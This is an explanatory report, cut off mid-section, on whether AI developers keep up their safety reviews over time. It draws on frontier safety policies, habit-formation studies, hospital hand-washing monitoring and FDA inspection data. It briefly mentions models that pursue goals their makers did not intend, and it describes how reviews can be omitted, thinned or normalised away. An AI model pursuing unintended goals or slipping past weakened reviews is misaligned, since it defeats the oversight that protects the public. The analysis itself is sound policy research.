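# Do safety-review practices at AI developers last? Evidence from habit research, NASA and the developers' own record

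## What a safety review is and how one can weaken

In a safety review, an AI developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, judges the results and decides whether and how people may use the model. Developers write and publish their own rules for these reviews in documents generally called frontier safety policies. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of these policies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and highly autonomous AI systems.

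Researchers have graded the policies many times, but *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points out that they grade the text as it stands on the day they read it. Those grades don't show whether a developer keeps following its policy. A company can write a good procedure, follow it carefully for its first few models, and three years later be doing something much weaker under the same name.

### One review from start to finish

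A safety review starts with tests of the model. The testers have to bring out the model's full abilities, because a dangerous model will look safe if they prompt it badly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research group that proposed such policies in 2023, gives Anthropic's tests of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. To judge the danger from biological weapons, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, checked whether it could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

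Reviewers then compare the results with a threshold, a level of ability or risk at which the policy requires a set response. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Someone has to judge whether a model has reached either threshold, because a test score doesn't settle it. Reasonable people could look at the same trial and disagree about whether the help that novices got was "meaningful". Some developers prefer to define thresholds in words, and Microsoft argues in its policy that this leaves room for judgement while the science is young. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical scores.

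If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer must choose safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others limit what users can do with the model, for instance by filtering questions and answers or monitoring accounts. OpenAI requires safeguards for a "High" model before release, and for a "Critical" model during development as well. If the safeguards fall short, the developer is supposed to stop. Of the twelve policies in METR's survey, nine contain conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

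Technical staff do most of the work up to this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens next at OpenAI. Staff put the test results into one report and the planned safeguards into another. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and can do so without the group's participation. The board of directors can reverse the decision. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic sent similar reports to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared their decision with the board and an outside oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

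Stelling and her co-authors scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria. Ten of the twelve developers earned at least half marks for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead, but seven earned 10% or less for giving anyone a standing role in challenging management. Although the policies are fairly clear about who decides, they are much vaguer about who may object, which matters a good deal once a launch date is close.

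The last step is the system card, or model card, a report on tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. It is usually the only detailed account of the review available to outsiders.

Real reviews are less linear than this. OpenAI now spreads its checks over the life of a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, for use by its own staff and for public release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published two months earlier, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Spreading out the checks creates more points at which a company can do the review well or badly.

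### How the policies spread

Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the UK government and the Republic of Korea announced that sixteen companies had signed a set of voluntary pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later.

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA archives in full, the signatories promised to assess risks before releasing a model, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold, they promised not to develop or release the model at all. They also promised to assign enough staff and resources to meet these commitments. That last promise attracts little attention,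 though a review can lose its resources long before the rules stop requiring it.

The deadline worked at least in getting policies published. According to the dates in Zhu's collection, seven developers published their first policy or draft between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the French summit. METR counted twelve published policies in an earlier edition of its survey, in March 2025, and Zhu still found twelve developers with a policy in September 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI among the signatories without one. IBM summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI.

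Parts of this are no longer voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it since 1 January 2026. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

### Persistence and how it fails

A practice persists if people still carry it out, with the same substance, after the effort to introduce it has ended. A review that happens on schedule but no longer examines much has not persisted, and neither has a thorough review that the company runs only when it has time.

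Suppose a developer's policy gives every new model a four-week review. Testers get two weeks, the safety group gets one week to read the results and question the testers, and the final week is for safeguards and the executive's decision. In the main test, novices work through a laboratory procedure, half with the model's help and half without. If the helped group completes at least 20 percentage points more of the steps, the model has crossed the threshold and needs extra safeguards.

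Omission means that the developer skips a required review or does it late. For example, a company might respond to a rival's launch within days by releasing a model that nobody has reviewed. It might then run the tests the following month, or decide that the model was only a minor update and never run them. A developer can also omit part of a review. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its policy promised to share test results. xAI may still have run the tests without publishing the results.

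Thinning is harder to spot, because the review still takes place and the final report has something written under every heading. The review takes nine days, and the testers recruit twelve novices, down from sixty. They go without the outside biologist, who couldn't come at short notice. The safety group receives the results the evening before it meets.

In a formal revision, the company changes the written rule. It might cut the four weeks to two, raise the threshold from 20 points to 30, or replace the number with a phrase such as "a substantial increase". It might also tighten the rule, so a revision counts as a failure of persistence only when the new rule is less strict.

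The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. It describes a group that, through its own proper procedures, comes to accept results that were warnings under its earlier standard. In the invented company, the review still takes four weeks and includes every test. One model scores 21 points, just over the policy's limit of 20. The safety group finds that two of the helped novices had worked in a laboratory before, so the true effect is probably smaller. It approves the model without the extra safeguards and writes down why. The next model scores 23. The group rereads its old memo, notes that nothing bad followed the last release, and approves again. The model after that scores 26. The group signs each decision and records its reasons, and the written limit remains 20 throughout.

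A fifth possibility is that the practice stays the same while the models change. The company runs the same test, with the same number of novices, for the same four weeks, and interprets a 20-point result the same way. But the test measures how well a model coaches a person, and the newest model can operate laboratory software and order supplies with almost no human involvement. The practice has persisted by the definition above, but it protects people less than it did. Developers know about this problem in general terms. Microsoft, for example, commits to testing its models again at least every six months because new tools and further training can add abilities after the first review.

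One of these failures can also lead to another. If reviews have been taking nine days for a year, somebody will eventually suggest changing the policy to say nine days, and after that edit the practice will match the rule.

### What outsiders can see

People outside a company can read its rules, see when it publishes things, and learn about incidents that become public. They can't attend the meeting where the safety group discusses a score of 23, and they usually can't find out how many hours the testers had or which objections the executive overruled.

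This makes some failures much easier to see than others. Outsiders can often spot an omission by comparing the date a model went on sale with the date its system card appeared. A formal revision leaves two texts to compare, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, from September 2023 to version 3.4. Thinning and normalization of deviance leave almost no public evidence unless an insider speaks or a detailed system card reveals them. An incident may show that something went wrong, but not necessarily what. If a criminal used the invented company's model to make a weapon, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the review had been rushed or had been careful but excused a bad score. One would therefore expect the public record to show many changed rules and few thinned reviews, whether or not thinning is common.

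Professional graders have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that scores AI companies on safety, tried to establish how far each company had put its policy into practice. Where it judged a policy "substantially implemented", it relied on the company's own survey answers. For others, it recorded that the extent of implementation was unclear. Stelling and colleagues stress that a company may do more in private than it promises in public, or promise a lot and not follow through. They argue that nobody outside the company can tell which without independent audits.

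Audits would help, depending on what the auditor checks. Anthropic's May 2025 policy committed the company to roughly yearly third-party reviews, but only of whether it had followed the procedure. An auditor with that brief would catch an omitted review, but might well pass a nine-day review if the policy set no minimum time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found policies that lacked genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority.

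Governments are starting to get a little more information than the public does. The California law requires large developers to send a state office regular assessments of the risks from their own use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. The company still writes the assessment, so the value of the arrangement depends on how much the state verifies.

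### When a changed rule is a better rule

Rules are what outsiders can see best, but a loosened rule is not always a sign of decay. The Seoul signatories said from the start that their approaches might evolve as the science did, and promised to publish their reasons for any changes. Some changes plainly add to a policy, as when several developers updated theirs in 2025 to cover harmful manipulation and models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. And when a company's models have outgrown its tests, it has to rewrite something, so it would be more worrying if its rules stayed the same.

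Loosened rules are difficult to judge. Suppose the invented company cuts its review from four weeks to two. Its engineers may have automated the slowest tests, so that the safety group now gets better results in half the time, or a rival may have been about to launch. The policy's new wording would be the same in either case. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

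Developers' own explanations of their revisions help only partly. Zhu checked eight revisions for which the developer had published some account of the changes. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction. Zhu does not treat these failures as proof of concealment, because the people who write the summaries may be more eager to describe what they have added. California requires developers to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change, but even a sincere justification can leave out an important clause.

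It helps to know whether the company announced the change before it had a model that could be released only under the new rule, and whether the number of tests stayed the same when the review was cut to fewer weeks. The most telling check is whether the old rule would have stopped the next model the company releases.

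## Studies of people forming and losing habits

People at an AI developer have to repeat its safety review for every new model. Psychologists have long studied how individuals come to repeat an action and what makes them stop. Their subjects do things like drink water with lunch or go to the gym, so the results don't transfer directly to a company deciding whether to release a model. But the studies do measure how long a habit takes to form and how fast it fades after outside encouragement ends.

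In psychology, a habit is a learned link between a cue and an action. The first time someone flosses after brushing their teeth, they have to remember to floss and decide to do it. After enough repetitions in the same bathroom, putting down the toothbrush prompts them to floss with very little thought. Psychologists call this automaticity. An automatic action takes little effort, and people may start it without meaning to or without noticing. Automaticity is different from frequency, because someone who has to persuade herself to go running every morning may run as often as someone who does it from habit.

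### How long a habit takes to form

The best-known measurements come from Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*. They recruited 96 volunteers, nearly all postgraduate students. Each volunteer picked a healthy action that they didn't already do and attached it to a once-a-day event, for example eating a piece of fruit with lunch or running for fifteen minutes before dinner. The volunteers tried to do this every day for 84 days and reported on a website whether they had. They also rated how far they agreed with seven statements about the action, such as that they did it without thinking, and these ratings were added up to give an automaticity score between 0 and 42. The researchers offered £30 to everyone who took part for all 84 days, whether or not they formed a habit.

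Fourteen people stopped entering data by day 60, which left 82 with enough to analyse. For many of them, automaticity rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each person's scores, and the fit was good for 39 of the 82. Among those 39, the median time to reach 95% of the plateau was 66 days, and the range was 18 to 254 days.

The 66-day figure, often quoted as the time it takes to form a habit, comes from fewer than half of the volunteers with usable data. Of the other 43, eight showed no increase in automaticity, four levelled off too low to count as having a habit, and most of the rest had scores that didn't follow the curve. The study lasted 84 days, so any longer time, including the 254 days, is a projection from the fitted curve.

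Consistency seems to have mattered. People whose scores followed the curve had typically done their action on 88% of the days they reported, compared with about 60% for those whose scores stayed flat, levelled off low or fitted the curve badly. Although all the participants had chosen their action and wanted it to become a habit, Lally and her co-authors judged that about half hadn't done it consistently enough to form one.

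A single missed day did little harm. William James had argued in 1890 that a habit needs unbroken practice, so Lally and colleagues examined 140 occasions when someone had done the action three times running and then skipped it. Automaticity fell by an average of 0.29 points after a miss. When people resumed the next day, their scores ended up 0.55 points higher than before the miss, compared with a gain of 0.79 points over a similar stretch with no miss. Longer gaps seem to do more harm. Lally and colleagues cite an earlier study by Christopher Armitage in which people who missed a whole week of exercise were less likely to keep going afterwards, though some may have missed it because they were already losing interest.

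### The habit curve and a worked example

The curve in the study has this equation:

y = a − b·exp(−cx)

Here y is the automaticity score on day x, and a is the plateau. The gap between the starting score and the plateau is b, and c sets how quickly that gap closes. Each day closes the same fraction of whatever gap remains, so early repetitions add much more than later ones. To find the day on which the score reaches 95% of the plateau, set y equal to 0.95a. Then b·exp(−cx) has to equal 0.05a, and solving for x gives:

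x = −ln(a/20b)/c

A person with a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.04, which are close to the median values in the study, starts with a score of 5 and reaches about 15 after ten days and about 26 after thirty. For the 95% point, a/20b is 35/600, or about 0.058. Its natural logarithm is about −2.84, and dividing by −0.04 gives 71 days. The score rises by about ten points in the first ten days and by less than one point in the ten days before day 71.

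If the invented company from the previous section holds ten safety reviews a year, it will need just over seven years to complete 71. At that rate, even Anthropic, which has had a policy since September 2023, would have completed fewer than half that number.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the model is based on days rather than repetitions. The researchers would have preferred to count repetitions but didn't have a report for every day. People whose data fitted the curve well did their action on about 88% of days, so 71 days is roughly 62 repetitions, which would shorten the company's wait to about six years. A bigger problem is that the equation leaves out forgetting between repetitions, which would lengthen the wait. A volunteer who ate fruit with yesterday's lunch has had much less time to forget than a tester whose last review was five weeks ago. A review is also a long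 job shared among several people, and nobody would want all of it to become automatic.

A review done ten times a year, less than once a month, would not count as a habit even by a much looser standard. Ronis, Yates and Kirscht in 1988 counted an action as habitual once a person had done it at least ten times and at least twice a month, the only earlier estimate that Lally and her co-authors could find. Small steps inside a review, such as saving the log after every test run, might happen often enough to become habits. The review as a whole probably has to rely on something else, like a calendar or a manager who asks for the report.

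### How far the two-month figure holds

Later research hasn't made the estimate much firmer. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants. In the 12 studies whose scores could be combined, habit strength rose substantially, by 0.69 standard deviations, between the start and the end. But the comparison is with the same people before the programme, so the rise may include changes that would have happened anyway.

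Singh and his co-authors also judged that 11 of the 20 studies had a high risk of bias. Only four of the 20 reported how long a habit took to form. Two of those gave medians of 59 and 66 days, the latter from Lally's volunteers. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit. In a study of daily stretching, the average was 106 days for people who stretched in the morning and 154 for those who stretched in the evening. Across the studies, individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. "About two months" is therefore a fair middle figure for people who succeed, but a poor guide to how long any one person will need.

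If habits depend on cues, a stable setting should help them form. Stojanovic, Grund and Fries (2022), in *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment*, tested this with 95 students who spent six weeks building a short daily study habit. They told about half the students to keep to one place and time of day, and the rest to keep changing both. Average automaticity was 4.41 out of 10 in the stable group and 3.75 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance, so the experiment does not fully support the paper's title. Within the stable group, students reported more automaticity on days when the setting was more familiar. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because a disrupted day can affect both the setting and the studying.

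The researchers suggest that students who had to keep moving also had to plan every session, which may have kept them thinking about it. If so, people can keep up a practice without a stable cue, as long as they continue to plan it deliberately.

All these studies rely on people rating their own automaticity, which is difficult if they barely notice the action. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023), by Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues, instead uses records of more than 12 million gym check-ins and more than 40 million observations of handwashing in hospitals. For each person, the researchers used a statistical model to identify which circumstances predicted the action, such as the day of the week or the time since the last visit. They treated the habit as formed once the predictability of the person's behaviour had roughly levelled off. According to Caltech's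 *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, this took an average of about six months for the gym and a few weeks for handwashing.

Repetition may explain much of that difference. A supplement to the study, *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, gives the sizes of the original datasets, which work out at roughly 7,600 handwashing observations per hospital worker in about a year, compared with 200 check-ins per gym member over as much as fourteen years. A hospital worker could easily wash their hands more times in a few weeks than a gym member visits the gym in six months. Handwashing is also quicker and simpler, and some of the staff may have had the habit before the recording began. Predictability is an imperfect measure of habit, because someone who is free only on Tuesdays will go to the gym on predictable days, however much thought each visit takes.

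### How habits weaken

Researchers have done much less work on how habits fade from day to day. In *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life*, Edgren, Baretta and Inauen (2024) spent 91 days following 194 people who each wanted to cut down on sitting, unhealthy snacks, alcohol or smoking. Participants spent the first week noticing what triggered the behaviour. Then each chose one cue, such as morning coffee for a smoker, and wrote an if-then plan for dealing with it. At the end of each day, they rated how automatic the old behaviour was.

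Habit strength often dropped quickly and then levelled off. Using their main method, the researchers could estimate how long this took for only 42 people, or 22% of the sample. Those people's habits took between 1 and 65 days to level off, and typically under two weeks. The researchers are wary of the shortest times, since a habit that settles at a new level in one day doesn't fit theories of habit and may reflect a problem with the questionnaire. The estimate also includes only people whose scores fell past the midpoint of the scale, so it leaves out those whose habits barely weakened. Some participants' habits stayed strong throughout, and others weakened and then recovered. A few people reported no drop in habit strength even while successfully avoiding the behaviour.

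A randomised trial published in 2026, *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength*, produced a similarly wide range. For the 66 people whose habit strength came close to a new, lower plateau within the study, getting there took 22 days on average, with a range of 1 to 79 days. Participants also didn't always follow the procedure, and 35% of the if-then plans didn't match the strategy the researchers had assigned.

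The people in both studies were trying to break habits they didn't want, and they had a plan and a regular questionnaire that reminded them of it. By contrast, a good habit such as a safety review at an AI developer can slip without any plan, while everyone is busy with something else. It isn't obvious which process should be faster. Smoking rewards the smoker every time, which ought to make it harder to lose than a checklist that gives nobody any immediate pleasure. But people who neglect a checklist aren't actively fighting the urge to fill it in. So the 65 days don't establish an upper limit on how long a neglected review survives.

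### When the letters or payments stop

Experiments in which an outside push ends resemble neglect more closely. The largest here, reported in Allcott and Rogers (2014), *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, covered 234,000 households at three sites in the United States. The company Opower mailed reports to a randomly chosen group of these households every month or every three months. Each report compared the household's electricity use with that of similar neighbours and offered tips for saving energy. After about two years, Opower stopped sending reports to about 36,000 of the recipients, chosen at random. The researchers could then compare households that had never received reports, households that still did, and households whose reports had ended.

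Daily meter readings from one of the utilities showed that, at first, households cut their consumption within days of each report and then gradually used more again. Among households that received reports every three months, nearly all of the new saving from an early report had gone by day 80. If Opower had stopped after one or two reports, the whole effect might have disappeared within months.

After two years of letters, the savings lasted much longer. Households in the second year were using about 3% less electricity than the comparison group. Once the letters stopped, the saving shrank by only 10% to 20% a year, four to eight times slower than the decline between early letters. On a straight-line projection it would take five to ten years to vanish, although the researchers followed the households for less than three years after the letters ended. Over that period, households that still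 received letters saved 50% to 60% more than those whose letters had stopped.

Some of the saving may have come from things people bought, so it isn't clear that two years of practice creates a lasting habit. An efficient refrigerator, for example, keeps saving electricity whether or not its owner keeps up any habit. Allcott and Rogers checked the utilities' records of rebates for appliances, insulation and similar improvements. At one site, 48 in every 1,000 households that received reports had claimed a rebate, compared with 44 in every 1,000 households that didn't receive them. This difference accounted for only a small part of the saving. The rest came from some mixture of habits and smaller purchases, such as lightbulbs, that left no record, and the experiment can't separate them. In a safety review, a tester's custom of reading through the failed answers is more like the habit of turning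 off the lights, which people have to keep up, than a test that runs automatically before every release.

Economists have also paid people to go to the gym and watched what happened when the money stopped. In many of these experiments the payments lasted about a month. Buyalskaya and colleagues quote an early study's conclusion that paying for enough visits seemed to push some people past a threshold, after which they kept going. A later paper raises the possibility that more of its subjects would have kept up their attendance if the programme had lasted longer. That seems reasonable, because if a gym habit takes six months to form, a month of payments will end while most people are still deciding afresh about each visit. A drop in attendance afterwards would then show that the habit had never formed, and would be little evidence of how long an established one lasts.

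### Losing the novelty, the incentive or the cue

In the electricity experiment, households' immediate reaction to each new report shrank to less than a fifth of its original size after the first four reports, but their total saving kept growing. Someone who measured only the reaction would have concluded that the programme was failing. It can therefore be misleading to say that the novelty has worn off, as people tend to when a practice fades after a launch. A safety team may similarly stop finding its test results exciting and still run every test properly.

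In the classic test of whether a habit outlasts its incentive, researchers trained rats to press a lever for food and then made the food unpleasant. Rats with enough training went on pressing, which suggests that the cue was driving them and the reward no longer mattered much. Buyalskaya and her co-authors describe an experiment with a similar result in people. Cinema-goers with a strong popcorn habit kept eating even when the popcorn was stale. When people with the same strong habit watched a film in a meeting room, without the usual cue, they ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh.

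The evidence from people is mixed, though. Other laboratories have failed to reproduce some of the human experiments, and Buyalskaya and her co-authors found no such indifference to reward in the everyday changes in their data. They did find that people with more predictable gym attendance responded less to StepUp, a programme that rewarded visits. That fits the idea that habit makes rewards matter less, but some of these people may have had less room to increase their visits.

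A change of cue can disrupt a practice that people still value. Stojanovic and his co-authors cite research in which students' exercise and newspaper-reading habits broke down when they moved to a new university. Voting, like a safety review, happens rarely. When Los Angeles County merged polling places, turnout fell substantially, and extra postal votes made up only part of the loss. Some voters may have lost the cue of a familiar place, but others had further to travel. Buyalskaya and colleagues also doubt whether "habit" is the right word for something people do so seldom.

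The usual cue for a safety review is a planned release. If a company moves from a few large launches to a stream of small updates, or uses a model internally for months before selling it, there may be no single day on which anyone thinks to start the review. The staff might care about it as much as ever, and a bonus for good reviews wouldn't help them notice that one was due. A fixed schedule, such as Microsoft's promise to test its models again at least every six months, would give them a cue even when there is no launch.

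## Workplace records after monitoring or inspection changes

Hospitals and drug factories resemble an AI developer more closely than a gym or a household does. Their staff have to follow procedures whether or not they chose them, often while short of time, and someone else checks their compliance. Both also have records spanning many years, which researchers have used to study what happens after a hospital starts or stops monitoring its staff, and how a factory's standards change in the time after an inspection.

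### Hand-washing under electronic monitoring

Hospital guidelines tell caregivers to clean their hands whenever they enter or leave a patient's room, and most studies find that they do so less than half the time. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) examined 71 units in 42 hospitals that began tracking hand-washing electronically. More than 5,200 nurses and other caregivers wore radio badges. Sensors detected when a badge entered a room and whether its wearer used the soap or sanitiser dispenser, and managers could look up each person's record. The data cover three and a half years and about 20 million occasions when someone should have washed.

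The dispensers were already counting their own use before the badges were activated. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports a starting level of 28.4 uses per bed per day. The average jumped to 46 when the tracking began, kept rising until the twentieth month, and then slowly declined. By the third year it had returned to its level in the first month of monitoring, which was still far above the starting level. The researchers calculated that ten years of similar decline would erase the whole gain.

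RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) reports the same improvement as a rise from about 40% to about 55% of required occasions. Even with a badge recording every visit, caregivers skipped nearly half of their required hand-washing. Of the 71 units, 55 improved, and the gains were larger in units where caregivers had washed their hands more often before the badges arrived.

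Some units then stopped using the badges, typically after about a year, when the budget ran out. RFID Journal counts twelve such units, while Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) counted nine in a conference abstract with the same title as their paper. Some hospitals left the dispenser counters running, so the researchers could still measure use. Dispenser use in these units averaged 35 per bed per day before the badges were introduced and 28.4, about a fifth less, after they were dropped.

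RFID Journal reports a much smaller drop for these units, from 46% of required occasions before the system to 44% after it. Both measures fell below their starting level, but a loss of a fifth is serious, while two percentage points might hardly matter. The dispenser count is probably the more direct measure, since without badges the system could no longer tell who had entered a room. But the count also falls when beds are empty.

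In the average unit, hand-washing was still improving after a year, so units that gave up their badges at that point were probably not already in the slow decline that began elsewhere after month 20.

### What the hospitals' choices leave open

Nobody assigned hospitals to the monitoring at random, so the researchers relied on the 71 units' different start dates, which were spread over three years. The improvement came when each unit's own badges went live, and workers who had no badge didn't change. A national hygiene campaign would have improved units with and without badges at the same time. This is good evidence that something happening inside the units when the badges went live made people wash more.

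The study doesn't establish that the badges alone improved hygiene. A hospital that buys such a system may also be about to take hygiene more seriously in other ways. Proventix, which made the system, advised customers to add feedback, goals, competitions and incentives after measuring a baseline. The researchers worked from Proventix's data without visiting the hospitals and didn't study what managers did with the results, so they can't say whether the decline after month 20 came from caregivers getting used to their badges or from managers losing interest in the reports. The later data also come from fewer units, because only those that started early had three years of records.

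The comparison for the units that stopped is even weaker. There were only about ten of them, and they stopped partly because of money problems. A hospital that can't afford its badges may also be cutting staff, and busier nurses wash their hands less. These units had also started with above-average use, measured over a few weeks. If use was unusually high in those weeks, some of the later fall would be a return to normal.

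### Crowding out

Staats and his co-authors had half expected the fall below the starting level because of earlier research on what economists call crowding out, in which an outside reason for doing something can displace a person's own reasons. Suppose a nurse washes her hands because she doesn't want to infect her patients. Then the hospital gives her a badge, her manager starts sending her a weekly score, and she gradually comes to think of washing as something she does for the score. When the hospital stops using the badge and the score, her original motive may not come back straight away, and until it does she may wash less than she did before the monitoring began.

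Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, gives this explanation in *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, from Washington University in St. Louis, but says they had data only on when people used the dispensers and none on the underlying psychology. RFID Journal mentions another possibility, that staff took the end of monitoring as a sign that management no longer cared. If so, the nurse's own motives might be unchanged, but she would have changed her view of what the hospital wants from her.

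The two explanations call for different remedies. If staff have misread their managers, a hospital could prevent much of the damage by explaining that the money has run out and continuing to talk about infections. If monitoring has weakened people's own motives, an explanation would help less, and a short monitoring programme could be worse than none. To find out which is right, researchers would have to ask caregivers about their reasons before, during and after monitoring, and preferably choose at random which units lose it.

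Habit seems to have given little protection, even though caregivers get so much practice at washing their hands. In *Simple Actions, Complex Habits*, Steiny Wellsjo (2021) analysed 123 million hand-washing occasions for 13,606 workers in 32 hospitals. The average worker had 68 of these occasions in a twelve-hour shift. Some workers did seem to wash automatically. Over a long shift, hand-washing slipped 43% less among people who washed most often than among people who washed least, as one would expect if it took them less attention.

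These habits were tied to particular places. Workers washed more in rooms they had visited more often. Their rate dropped by 3.0 percentage points when they covered a shift in another department, and by 1.4 points when they came back from a long break. But these drops were small, and the units that gave up their badges kept the same rooms and dispensers. If a year of monitoring had turned the extra washing into habit, most of it should have continued after the badges were gone. It looks as though people had been making a conscious effort because they were being monitored.

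That doesn't necessarily contradict Buyalskaya and colleagues' estimate that hand-washing habits form within weeks, because they measured how predictable the behavior was, and a nurse who washes only at the start of each shift is very predictable.

### When the sensors stay and the meetings stop

In a smaller study, electronic monitoring continued after managers stopped presenting the data to staff. *Hand hygiene compliance of healthcare workers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) followed 19 doctors and 53 nurses in a surgical department that was monitored throughout. While managers held meetings to present the department's data, staff washed their hands on 58% of the required occasions. The rate was 46% after the meetings ended and 34% during the pandemic.

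People washed their hands less even though the system was still recording, so the meetings appear to have done much to keep handwashing up. The last drop is striking because it came during the pandemic, when staff had rarely had a more obvious reason to wash their hands, but the pandemic also changed so much about hospital work that the drop is hard to interpret. The study covers only one department and has no comparison group. One of its researchers also works for the company that developed the monitoring system, and that company has an interest in showing that hospitals need continuing programmes.

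Monitoring can also lose its effect while it is running and regain it after a pause. *Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene?*, in Becker's ASC Review, describes a rehabilitation unit in Toronto where researchers installed a monitoring system three times, at six-month intervals. Dispenser use rose when the system was in place, declined as monitoring continued, and recovered at the start of the next period, apparently because of the restart.

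### Drug factories between inspections

Inspections follow a similar pattern of visits and gaps, but over years rather than months. Drug factories have to follow written routines for tasks such as cleaning equipment and recording each batch. Customers can't check the result by looking at a pill, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends inspectors. *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) used FDA inspection data from the worldwide drug industry to study whether factories keep following their routines.

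Anand and his co-authors inferred how well plants followed their routines from inspection results, without observing the work directly. If plants last inspected four years ago tend to do worse at their next inspection than similar plants inspected a year ago, that suggests adherence slips between visits. It also suggests each visit restores adherence, since otherwise the date of the last one wouldn't matter. The researchers found that this decay was widespread, that inspections halted it, and that its extent differed significantly between plants.

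Time since the last inspection enters their model as a natural logarithm. If t is that time and β is the strength of the effect, the model contains a term of this form:

β · ln(t)

Every doubling of t then adds the same amount, 0.69β, so going from one year to two has the same effect as going from two to four. The second year adds 0.69β, the third 0.41β and the fourth 0.29β. Most of the slippage comes early, as in the habit curve in the previous section, but a logarithm never levels off. The assumed shape therefore implies that a plant nobody inspects keeps getting worse, but more and more slowly.

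In the model, the effect of time can also differ with the result of the previous inspection. One term multiplies ln(t) by a variable called POutcomeVA, which probably marks plants whose last inspection ended with the FDA letting the company correct the problems voluntarily. *Erratum* (2020), which the journal published early that year, corrects the estimate for this term from −0.037 to 0.037. The sign determines whether those plants slip faster or slower than others, so anyone who used the original table to decide which plants to revisit first could have got the order wrong. The correction changes only that entry, not the general findings about decay and inspections.

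Factors other than decay could also affect the pattern. An inspector who visits after four years has more records to check, and so more chances to find a mistake, even if the plant makes mistakes at a constant rate. Expectations also change, so a factory that does exactly what it did four years ago may now fall short, like the invented company in the first section whose unchanged test no longer suited its newest model. The FDA also decides which plants to visit. If it returned sooner to plants that worried it, short gaps would coincide with bad results, and the study would understate the decay.

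Anand attributes the decline to complacency. In the University of Illinois' *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, he says organisations don't necessarily get better at what they do every day. He thinks companies have to make stability an explicit goal, but often neglect it because they are also trying to develop new products. AI developers also need their staff to keep routines stable while developing new products, which usually have launch dates.

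Mergers appeared to cause decay, while acquisitions appeared to halt it. Anand suggests that after a merger people compete over who is in charge and worry about their jobs, which distracts them from routine work. In an acquisition, the buyer is usually the larger and healthier firm and may bring better quality control. The study did not test this explanation, but it is plausible and fits the idea that adherence depends on whether somebody with authority is paying attention to it.

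Gies College of Business (2025) describes a later study by Anand and three colleagues, which found that bad inspection outcomes at drug factories were associated with fewer drug shortages afterward, even though officials and researchers had linked shortages to quality problems in factories. One possible explanation is that a bad result forces a company to repair what it had been neglecting. If inspections do renew a practice in this way, laws that make AI developers report to a public body might have a similar effect.

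### A hospital programme that lasted

Decay isn't inevitable, and the best-known counterexample is the Keystone project in Michigan, which aimed to prevent bloodstream infections among intensive care patients. These patients often need a catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. The project asked doctors and nurses to follow five existing recommendations: wash their hands, cover themselves and the patient with full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid putting the catheter in the groin where possible, and remove any catheter that was no longer needed.

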